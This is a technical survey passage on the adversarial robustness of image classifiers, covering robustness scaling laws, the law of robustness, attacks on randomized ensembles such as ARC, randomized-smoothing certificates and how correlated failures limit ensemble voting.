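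Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied size and data together. They adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the test loss with

$$\mathcal{L}(p, D) = \frac{A}{p^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

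where p is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. B and E also depend on the quality of the images. Adding parameters reduces only the first term, so a network trained on too few images soon stops improving. With the best synthetic images, this fit implies that a defender with ten times the computation should use about three times the parameters and slightly more than three times the images.

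The previous record holder had 267 million parameters, too many for its training budget according to the fit. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They also estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to robustness unless the amount of training is also known.

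### The best results so far

With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNet-94-16, which has about 366 million parameters, and reached 73.71%, still the highest figure on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. That figure comes from the paper's own AutoAttack test and is not on the leaderboard.

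Wu and colleagues also varied size and training time separately. In the table, a training time of 1 means 2,000 epochs, and the parameter counts are for the standard designs.

| Network | Parameters | Training time | Unchanged images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | about 85 million | 1 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | about 300 million | 1 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | about 85 million | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
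| ViT-L/2 | about 300 million | 5 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The larger network scored 0.9 points higher than the smaller one at equal training time. Training the smaller network three times as long added 1.2 points. Training the larger network for longer produced the largest improvement, which is consistent with the fit by Bartoldson and colleagues.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder image sets. The best entry for CIFAR-100 on RobustBench in April 2026 was a single WideResNet-70-16 with 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%. On ImageNet, researchers usually halve the limit to 4/255. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed a record of 38.61%, since beaten, with Swin-B, a transformer of about 88 million parameters. ViT-B, which is almost the same size, reached 34.62% with the same method, so a network's design can change its robust accuracy by several points even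 when the number of parameters stays about the same.

Size also helps outside adversarial training, at least against weaker attacks. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in size reduced the attack success rate by 13.4% on average, while a tenfold increase in data reduced it by 3.2%. The attacks were random noise, masks, inserted objects, image corruptions and style changes. None of them uses gradients to find the worst perturbation, so size may not matter more than data against white-box attacks.

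### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke give a theoretical reason for robust networks to be large. They measure a function's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" when its output is above 0 and "dog" when it is below. If the output for an image is 1 and the Lipschitz constant is 2, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 0.5 can change the label.

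Take n training examples, each described by d numbers, and a model f with p parameters. If the labels contain noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise level, then with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The symbol ≳ leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples with d dimensions, but a smooth fit requires about nd. For 10,000 examples with 100 dimensions, a model with 10,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, and the bound falls to about 1 only at a million parameters.

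The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that any one of them fits. In high dimensions, a smooth function stays close to its average on most inputs, so it can rarely match random labels. For a single function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of fitting n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most about

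$$e^{\,p - nd/L^2}.$$

This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the bound.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function of them stays close to its average, or they come from a mixture of such distributions. Normal distributions and points spread evenly over a sphere qualify, in high dimensions.
- The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training data below the noise level.
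- The weights have a limited size, and a small change in them changes the output only slightly.
- The model has a single numerical output, and the main theorem measures its error by squared differences.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension by Das and colleagues to common classification losses, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and training examples that are not independent. The isoperimetry assumption matters most for the size estimate. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without this assumption, on the order of n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit.

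Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so they replace d with a smaller effective dimension. For handwritten digits, they estimate that nd is between 1 million and 10 million, while the robust networks of Mądry and colleagues had between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than the robust networks of 2021 had. But the law concerns smoothness and error on the training data, not robust accuracy on new images, and Bubeck and Sellke describe the connection between the two as an open problem. The law also sets only a minimum size, so training a network of that size may not make it robust.

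The law does not specify how a defender should divide parameters among members. An averaged ensemble with fixed members is one function, and all its stored weights count towards p, so it has the same bound as a single network with as many parameters. Each member's own bound is higher. For example, if four members each hold a quarter of the parameters and each fits the noisy data alone, each member's minimum Lipschitz constant is twice that of the single network. Averaging can make up for this because steep slopes in opposite directions cancel. A randomized ensemble cannot get this benefit because it uses only one member for each answer.

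The law also applies to recombined layers, because a shared weight counts only once. Choosing among the 2^21 paths in Ensemble-in-One multiplies the number of functions by about 2 million, but this adds only 15 to the exponent in the proof, where the parameter count p is in the hundreds of thousands. For pruned networks, Bubeck and Sellke show that only the remaining weights count, apart from a logarithmic factor in the original size.

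### The reply from the ensemble side

Supporters of ensembles can object that a single network's gains also shrink with size and depend heavily on data. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which RobustBench also lists, WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it. The smaller WideResNet-34-20 scored 56.82% without extra data, so about 80 million more parameters added only 0.3 points. Wu and colleagues found an even larger effect of data with ViT-B/2, whose accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.9% with CIFAR-10 alone to 73.8% when synthetic images made up 90% of the training mix. A defender who cannot generate millions of good synthetic images may therefore gain little from a larger network.

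Adversarial training also takes more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that one adversarial training step, with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss, takes about nine times as much as an ordinary step. Their best network took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about 10^30, even with unlimited high-quality data.

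Bartoldson and colleagues' fit also predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%. To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made it look like something else. Leaving these out raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three people are a small sample, but if the estimate is roughly right, neither larger networks nor ensembles can eliminate all of the remaining error.

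A robust network can still benefit from being paired with a conventionally trained one that is more accurate on unchanged images, although adding more adversarially trained members has brought only small gains. MixedNUTS (2024) combines a ResNet-152 with a robust WideResNet-70-16 and scores 95.19% on unchanged images and 69.71% under attack on RobustBench. On the same leaderboard, a single WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of synthetic images scores 93.25% and 70.69%. Adding the second network therefore appears to raise ordinary accuracy by about two points and lower robustness by about one, which may suit a defender who expects few attacks.

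## Does the gain survive an attack on the whole set of sub-models?

Later attacks have only slightly reduced the accuracy of single adversarially trained networks. Sampled sub-models have rarely been tested as hard, even though an attacker who knows the stored weights can sample as many sub-models as the defender can.

Lee and colleagues ran one such test on random layer sampling. The attacker computes the perturbation on 1, 5, 10 or 15 sub-models drawn from two stored ResNet-50 networks, with the same small PGD limit as before (about 1.3/255). The defender then makes its predictions with newly drawn sub-models.

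| Sub-models attacked | One-step attack | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% | 70.9% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 60.5% | 65.3% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 58.7% | 60.9% | 82.3% |
| 15 | 63.1% | 60.2% | 81.7% |

Accuracy under PGD falls by 10.7 points and then almost levels off, but it stays 24 points above that of an unprotected network. Lee and colleagues conclude that the defence also withstands attacks on many sub-models.

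The one-step results give reason for doubt. An attacker with fifteen sub-models could ignore five of them and do as well as with ten, yet accuracy rose by 4.4 points. The attacker only has to shift the average of the sub-models that the defender will draw, and a larger sample should make that average easier to predict, so the attack probably did not suit its target. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the rise to the difficulty of finding a perturbation that fools more than ten sub-models. They do not state how the attacker combined the sub-models, so the cause is unclear.

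### What changes when the attacker averages gradients

The gradient of one sampled sub-model has a part shared by all the sub-models and a part specific to that sample. An attacker who follows the gradient of a single sample uses much of the perturbation limit on the specific part, which does not help against newly sampled sub-models, so the test amounts to a transfer attack.

The attacker can instead draw n sub-models with weights θ_1 to θ_n and average their gradients:

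$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \nabla_x J(\theta_r,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

When the attacker averages gradients over n sub-models, the parts specific to each sub-model partly cancel, and what remains of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For example, if a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across sub-models with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a single draw has the same sign as the mean 63% of the time. The average of ten draws has the same sign 85% of the time, and the average of a hundred draws more than 99.9%. The attacker should also draw new sub-models at every step, because the perturbation can otherwise fit a fixed set of fifteen as closely as it would fit one.

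The formula above averages the losses of separate sub-models, but random layer sampling averages their outputs, so an attacker facing it should also average the outputs and then compute one loss. Suppose two sub-models give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, so the mean is 0.455. Lowering the second probability to 0.0001 raises the average loss by 2.3 but reduces the mean probability only to 0.450. Lowering the first to 0.6 instead raises the average loss by just 0.2 but reduces the mean probability to 0.305.

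A thorough attack on random layer sampling might use 100 new draws in each of 100 steps, which takes 10,000 gradient computations per image, compared with 150 for 15 draws in each of ten steps. Lee and colleagues report no attack with close to 10,000 computations, so 60.2% is an upper estimate of robust accuracy at a very small perturbation limit.

### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named a common cause of inflated robustness results "obfuscated gradients". Gradient-based attacks fail because the gradient carries little useful information, but adversarial perturbations still exist. Randomness is one cause of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues circumvented most of the defences they examined by averaging over the randomness and repairing other kinds of uninformative gradient. Two years later, Lee and colleagues still listed hiding the gradient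 as one advantage of layer sampling.

According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020 include ADP and EMPIR, which combines networks of different numerical precision. In *Randomization matters* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues count five ensemble defences, including ADP, that failed against later adaptive attacks. They propose drawing one ensemble member at random instead of taking a vote.

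### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues describe defence as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses a perturbation for every image. They assume that perturbing an image carries a small penalty, so the attacker leaves it alone if no allowed perturbation would change its label. Under this assumption, no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best responses to each other, because once the defender has adapted to an attack, a different attack works better.

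They then prove that for every fixed classifier there is a mixture of two classifiers with a lower worst-case risk, with the attacker's penalty included. The second classifier is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. In their illustration, an attacker can fool a single classifier on eight points. Adversarial training prevents five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, which leaves seven. With an equal mixture, six of the original eight attacks succeed only half the time, as do three new ones. The expected number of successful attacks is 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

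Boosted adversarial training (BAT) is a practical version of this construction:

1. Train the first network adversarially.
2. Compute adversarial examples against it for the whole training set.
3. Train a second network on those examples in the ordinary way.
4. For each input, draw the first network with probability 1 − α and the second with probability α.

Pinot and colleagues set α to 0.2 after testing several values. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the mixture had 55% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%. The mixture lost two to three points of accuracy on unchanged images.

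The attack looked suitable because, with two members, the attacker can calculate the expected loss exactly from their probabilities instead of estimating it from random draws. Pinot and colleagues nevertheless warned that the method has no certified accuracy and that better attacks tend to appear. The theorem does not guarantee that the gain survives either, because it assumes exact best responses, which training can only approximate.

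### Why the expected loss can mislead the attacker

Dbouk and Shanbhag found the flaw using a picture in which two straight lines are the decision boundaries of two members. The image is a point that both members classify correctly. Suppose the first member errs if the attacker moves the point more than 1 unit to the right, and the second errs if the attacker moves it more than 1 unit up. The attacker can move the point at most 1.2 units in total, measured in ℓ2 distance.

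The attacker can fool the first member by moving the point 1.2 units to the right, which succeeds in half of all draws. But the gradient of the expected loss points diagonally, because both members contribute equally to it. An attack that follows this gradient from the original point moves along the diagonal and stops about 0.85 units to the right and 0.85 up, short of both lines. The attack therefore gives an accuracy of 100% when the true figure is 50%.

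For linear members f_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i with labels y of −1 and 1, the gradient of the expected loss is

$$g = -y\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i,$$

where α_i is the chance of drawing member i, and λ_i lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when that member is less sure of the right answer. A single classifier with the weights Σα_iλ_i w_i would give the attacker the same direction. Each PGD step therefore attacks this auxiliary classifier, which may not resemble any member of the ensemble.

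If the two members' gradients point in opposite directions, they can sum to zero, and the attack then never moves. GAL training aims for opposed gradients, so it could make a randomized ensemble look robust in this way.

The flaw concerns ensembles that choose a member at random. If the defender averages the two linear outputs instead, the result is a linear classifier, and the diagonal is the right direction in which to attack it. When the members are equally steep, the average errs only if the movements to the right and up add up to more than 2 units. A movement of length 1.2 gives a sum of at most 1.7, so the averaged ensemble is robust at this point, while the randomized one fails half the time.

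### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers (ARC), works towards fooling particular members and counts how many it has fooled.

1. Start with no perturbation and sort the members from the most to the least likely to be drawn.
2. Approximate the first member by a linear classifier near the current image. Find the nearest decision boundary, the distance to it and the direction g in which it lies.
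3. Push the current perturbation δ in that direction by an amount β, then scale the result to the permitted size.
4. Keep the result if the expected accuracy of the ensemble does not rise.
5. Continue with the next member, starting from the perturbation found so far. After the last member, make new linear approximations and repeat.

If all members are linear, one pass is enough, and the candidate in step 3 is

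$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta+\beta g}{\|\delta+\beta g\|_p}.$$

If the current member's boundary is within reach, the attacker chooses β large enough for the candidate to fool that member. In the two-line example, the attacker first moves 1.2 units to the right and fools the first member. The next candidate lies about 0.24 units to the right and 1.18 up. It fools the second member but no longer fools the first, so the expected accuracy stays at 50%.

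For linear members, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if every member classifies an image correctly and some allowed perturbation fools at least one, ARC finds a perturbation that does so. They do not prove that it finds the worst perturbation.

### Results for randomized ensembles

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT ensembles with five network designs on CIFAR-10 and attacked them in 20 steps with ε = 8/255. The single network in each row is the first member of that row's ensemble.

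| Network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Two-member ensemble, PGD on the expected loss | Two-member ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

For ResNet-20, an apparent gain of 15 points becomes a drop of five. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the accuracy of the ensemble of two ResNet-18 networks fell from 35.92% to 19.54%, below the 24.33% of its first member alone. Repeating the older attack on ResNet-20 from ten random starting points did not expose the problem. Accuracy rose slightly, to 62.95%, because the perturbation with the highest expected loss may fool fewer members than one with a lower loss.

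The size of the loss depends partly on how one tests the single network. Under ARC, the first ResNet-20 scores 42.36% by itself. Adding the second network doubles the weights but lowers robust accuracy by 1.7 points under the same attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of drawing each network and found that the ensemble was most robust under ARC when the defender always used the first.

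The members' separate scores were enough to rule out 61.10%. Under PGD, the first ResNet-20 was right on 45.66% of the images and the second on none. The defender draws the second about one time in ten. On the 54.34% of images where the attacker can fool the first member, only that rare draw can produce a right answer. On the others, the attacker can at least fool the second. Expected accuracy under attack is therefore at most

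$$0.9 \times 45.66\% + 0.1 \times 54.34\% = 46.5\%.$$

By the same reasoning, ARC also misses some perturbations, so its results are upper estimates too. On house-number photographs, the ensemble had 52.01% accuracy under ARC, but its members had 49.01% and 0% when attacked alone. An attacker who chose the better of the two single-member attacks for each image would reduce the ensemble's accuracy to at most 50%, whatever the draw probabilities.

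Because BAT has one robust member and one that fails completely under attack, Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE, drawing each with a probability of one third. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 43.36% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.88% under ARC.

Each of the three DVERGE members was about 87% accurate against perturbations computed on another member, so a perturbation that fools one member completely still leaves an expected accuracy of about 58%. ARC lowers the expected accuracy to 14.88%, which means that its perturbations fool more than 2.5 of the three members on average. These shared perturbations must have existed before ARC found them, but an attack on one member does not search for them. Low transfer between members is therefore weak evidence that an ensemble is safe.

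This result does not invalidate the white-box accuracies of averaged DVERGE ensembles, which were measured by attacking the averaged prediction. But those accuracies were also very low near this limit.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the number of members in a randomized ensemble of independently adversarially trained ResNet-20 networks. Each network scored about 62% against ℓ2 perturbations of length 128/255. Robust accuracy rose with the number of members under both attacks, but by less than three points from one member to eight. They recommend this simple ensemble as a baseline for new training methods.

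An attacker can reasonably target the averaged outputs when a defence samples layers at random with ten draws per prediction. With a single draw, as in the switching defences of 2019, the expected loss may be a misleading target. ARC goes through every sub-model in turn, which is practical for nine switched channels but not for the 2^L combinations of an L-layer network. The attacker would have to use a sample of those combinations, and the perturbation might then transfer imperfectly to the rest.

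### Ensembles with certified accuracy

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. Randomized smoothing provides one for large networks. The defender adds normally distributed noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. Formally, if F is the original classifier, the smoothed one is

$$G(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(F(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

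A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies in each class cannot change much. Suppose the leading class A wins with a probability of at least p_A. After a perturbation δ, its probability is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the answer stays the same, as long as δ is shorter than

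$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With σ = 0.5, a winning probability p_A of 0.84 gives a certified radius of 0.50, and 0.90 gives 0.64. The defender can only estimate p_A from a finite number of noisy copies, so uses a lower limit instead. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) uses 100 copies to pick the leading class and 100,000 more to find a lower limit with 99.9% confidence.

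They replace the single network F with an ensemble whose members see the same noisy copy and average their outputs. The members have the same design and training method and differ only in their random seeds. Noise makes the margin between the leading class and its rivals vary from copy to copy. If ζ is the correlation between members, averaging k of them multiplies the variance of the margin by

$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k} = \zeta + \frac{1-\zeta}{k}.$$

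When the average margin is on the correct side, lower variance makes more copies vote for the correct class, which raises p_A and the radius. Three members give two thirds of the possible reduction in variance, five give 80% and ten give 90%, whatever the correlation. This agrees with the experiments, where three to five members gave most of the gain in average certified radius.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-110 with σ = 0.5. An image counts only if the defender classifies it correctly and certifies at least the stated ℓ2 radius, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images, consistency training also rewards stable predictions under noise, and SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples made to fool the smoothed classifier.

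| Training | Members | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 6.6% |
| Gaussian | 10 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Consistency | 1 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 16.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 19.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 25.0% |

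Part of the gain from an ensemble is therefore real, but it is largest where the members are weakest. At radius 0.5, using ten members adds 7.6 percentage points of certified accuracy with Gaussian training and nothing with SmoothAdv. Horváth and colleagues certified 500 test images, so each image counts for 0.2 points and the smallest differences come from only a few images.

In a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so a guarantee at radius 1.75 also covers it. At this limit, the best ensemble has a guaranteed accuracy of 25.0%, compared with 23.4% for one network. These guarantees are far below the accuracies of over 70% that single networks have reached under AutoAttack, but no future attack can lower them.

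On ImageNet with σ = 1, Horváth and colleagues found that under consistency training, an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks had higher certified accuracy than a single one. It rose from 35.0% to 37.2% at radius 1 and from 24.4% to 28.6% at radius 2. Under Gaussian training, an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks had a larger average certified radius than a single ResNet-110, with 47% of its weights. Under consistency training, five ResNet-20 networks were enough to exceed the ResNet-110, with 79% of its weights.

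Smoothing also separates the effect of more random draws from that of more networks. Extra noisy copies only make the estimate of p_A more accurate, whereas extra networks can raise p_A itself. For one example image, Horváth and colleagues calculated that going from one network to fifty would increase the expected certified radius by 191%, while drawing fifty times as many noisy copies for one network would increase it by 28%.

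Certification can remain valid even if the defender does not run every member. In one version, the defender stops running members on a noisy copy if the first K agree. This stopping rule is part of the classifier whose votes the defender counts, so the guarantee covers it. With K = 2 and ten ResNet-110 networks, certification ran 3.25 times as fast and kept 81% of the ensemble's gain in average radius.

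A defender who returns the answer for a single noisy copy can also obtain a guarantee. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) show that an ℓ2 perturbation of length a can lower the expected accuracy of such a classifier by at most 2Φ(a/2σ) − 1, which is 38 percentage points when a equals σ. On CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, they report over 82% accuracy on unchanged images and a guaranteed 45% against perturbations of length 0.5. BAT has no such guarantee.

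### Checks for a curve of robustness against sample count

Few defences based on sampling have a useful certificate, so most claims still depend on attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high score under AutoAttack may mean either a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the score alone cannot distinguish the two. A graph of robust accuracy against the number of sampled sub-models has the same weakness at every point. Several checks would make it more believable:

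- For each number of sub-models that the defender uses, the tester raises the attacker's number until accuracy stops falling, with new draws at every step. If accuracy rises when the attacker has more sub-models, as in Lee and colleagues' one-step test, the tester should repair the attack first.
- The attack matches the way the defender combines the answers. Against averaging, the attacker uses the loss of the averaged output. Against random choice, the attacker counts the members that a perturbation fools, as in ARC.
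- The tester attacks every stored member separately and calculates the highest ensemble accuracy that the results allow. A measured accuracy above that limit is wrong.
- The tester also tries perturbations computed on another set of sub-models trained in the same way. If these do more damage than the white-box attack, the white-box attack has failed.
- For each image, the tester keeps the most damaging result from several attacks. Scionis and colleagues do this with attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. On 10 of 13 defences, their selected ℓ∞ attacks equalled or beat AutoAttack.
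- The graph covers a range of perturbation limits, up to one at which accuracy falls to zero. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 limit, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking, so an advantage at one limit may disappear at another.
- A single member and an ensemble of independently adversarially trained members face the same attacks. Without them, a rising curve could reflect stronger members or a weaker attack.

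## Do the sub-models fail independently, and how much can their number help?

Even with a sound attack, the benefit of extra sub-models depends on how often one perturbation fools several of them at once. A large ensemble of mediocre sub-models could be almost impossible to fool if their failures were unrelated, but adding more doesn't help if every perturbation that fools one sub-model fools them all.

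### Majority votes when failures are independent

Take an odd number M of members that decide by majority vote, and suppose a perturbation fools each member with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if more than half of the members err, which has the probability

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{j=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{M-j}.$$

For five members with p = 0.3, the probabilities of three, four and five errors are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002. The vote therefore fails about 16% of the time, roughly half as often as one member. With p = 0.6, the probabilities are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote fails about 68% of the time, more often than one member.

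| Members | Vote fails, p = 0.3 | Vote fails, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 11 | 8% | 75% |
| 21 | 3% | 83% |

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* studies large collections of different models that are almost equally accurate on the same task, known as Rashomon sets. For independent members with p below one half, it proves that

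$$P_{\text{fail}} \le e^{-M\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\frac12 \| p)} = \left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^{M}.$$

The proof uses the expected value of e^{tS}, where S is the number of members that err. Because the members err independently, this is a product with one factor per member, and choosing the best value of t gives the bound. With p = 0.3, each extra member multiplies the bound by 0.92. The bound is very loose for small ensembles, at 65% for five members and 16% for 21, but it drops below 0.02% for 101.

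### When failures are correlated

Some images are harder than others, which is enough to make failures correlated. Suppose half of the images are easy, with each member failing on 10% of them, and half are hard, with each member failing on 50%. The average failure rate is 30%. A majority vote of five members fails on 0.9% of the easy images and 50% of the hard ones, or about 25% overall, compared with 16% if every image had the same 30% failure rate. Adding members can remove the errors on easy images but leaves the failure rate on hard images at 50%, so the overall rate never falls below 25%.

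The correlation between two members' failures in this example is 0.19. A second theorem in the Rashomon paper covers members whose failures have a pairwise correlation of at most ρ:

$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{p(1-p)\,[1+(M-1)\rho]}{p(1-p)\,[1+(M-1)\rho] + M\left(\tfrac12-p\right)^2}.$$

As M grows, the bound approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{(\frac12-p)^2}{\rho\,p(1-p)}}.$$

For p = 0.3, this floor is 5% if ρ is 0.01, 21% if ρ is 0.05 and 34% if ρ is 0.1. A single member fails 30% of the time, so once ρ exceeds about 0.08, the theorem no longer guarantees that the vote beats a single member, however large the ensemble. The vote may still fail less often than the bound, because the proof uses only the mean and variance of the number of errors. In the example with easy and hard images, the bound approaches 50%, while the actual failure rate approaches 25%.

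### An attacker who knows all the members

Both theorems treat the perturbation for each image as fixed, and p is the failure rate under those perturbations. An attacker who knows the members can look for a perturbation that makes them fail together.

Suppose each candidate perturbation fools each of five members independently with probability 0.3. One candidate then defeats the majority vote 16% of the time. If the attacker tests 20 candidates whose results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. With 21 members, that chance falls to 41% for 20 candidates, but it is 93% for 100. Extra members therefore lengthen the search but don't necessarily make it fail. Real candidates are not independent of one another, but an attacker who follows gradients needs far fewer attempts than one who guesses.

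To estimate p for an ensemble, a tester needs to measure how often its members fail under one shared perturbation. Attacking each member separately doesn't give the right value either. In the DVERGE ensemble of three, a single member failed on 86% of images at ε = 0.01 when attacked alone. With p = 0.86, the voting formula predicts that the ensemble will fail on about 95% of images, but it failed on 63%. That ensemble averages its outputs instead of voting, but the gap is probably mainly because a single perturbation has to work against all the members at once and so harms each of them less.

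*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* tests simultaneous attacks on small decision trees. It selects up to ten trees, each time adding the one whose predictions differ most from those already chosen, and searches for changes to the input that fool every chosen tree. As the number of trees rose, the attacks became less effective against the individual trees. The paper concludes that an attacker has to choose between strong attacks that transfer poorly and weak ones that work against many models.

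This result may not carry over to ensembles of neural networks. The attack searched for inputs that fool all ten trees, although fooling six would be enough to win a majority vote. The search took exponential time because decision trees have no useful gradients. With neural networks, an attacker can calculate the gradients of all ten with about ten times the computation needed for one. The ARC attack on DVERGE showed that networks with low transfer between pairs can still share many adversarial perturbations.

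### Limits for randomized ensembles

For ensembles that draw one member at random, Dbouk and Shanbhag calculate how much the number of members can help without assuming independence. Consider two members with adversarial risks η₁ and η₂. Let q be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member, but not both with the same perturbation. If the defender draws each member half the time, the ensemble's risk is

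$$\eta = \tfrac12\,(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - q).$$

Without q, this would be the average of the two risks. Both members are vulnerable on every image in q, so the average counts each such image as a certain failure, but the attacker succeeds on it only half the time.

The random draw has a lower risk than the better member only if q is larger than the difference between the two members' risks. For example, if the risks are 0.50 and 0.55, q has to exceed 0.05. With q = 0.10, the random draw's risk is 0.475, which is 2.5 percentage points below the better member's.

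Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove that when this condition holds, drawing the two members with equal probability is the only optimal choice. Otherwise, the defender can do no better than always using the more robust member. For BAT, a search over draw probabilities had suggested 0.9 and 0.1 as the unique optimum. The theorem rules this out, which indicates that the attack used in the search was too weak.

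For M members with risks sorted from lowest to highest, the ensemble's risk satisfies

$$\min_{1\le k\le M} \frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; \eta \;\le\; \eta_M.$$

If the defender draws with equal probability from the k most robust members, the attacker can always target the weakest of them. That member has risk η_k and is drawn with probability 1/k, so the ensemble's risk is at least η_k/k. The theorem shows that unequal probabilities cannot bring the risk below the smallest value of η_k/k over all k, which is the lower limit.

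Three members with a risk of 0.5 each give values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.167, so the ensemble's risk could be as low as 0.167, but only if no perturbation ever fools two of them. Two members with risks of 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.4 and 0.45, so adding the weaker member cannot lower the risk below 0.4, even if the two have no weakness in common.

A second member is therefore useful only if its risk is less than twice that of the first. For later members, Dbouk and Shanbhag suggest as a rule of thumb that the risk of member m + 1 should be at most 1 + 1/m times that of member m. For example, the fifth member's risk should be at most 25% above the fourth's. If all members but one fail completely under attack, as in BAT, the lower limit on risk is the smaller of η₁ and 1/M. With η₁ = 0.4, a defender would need at least three members to have any chance of a gain.

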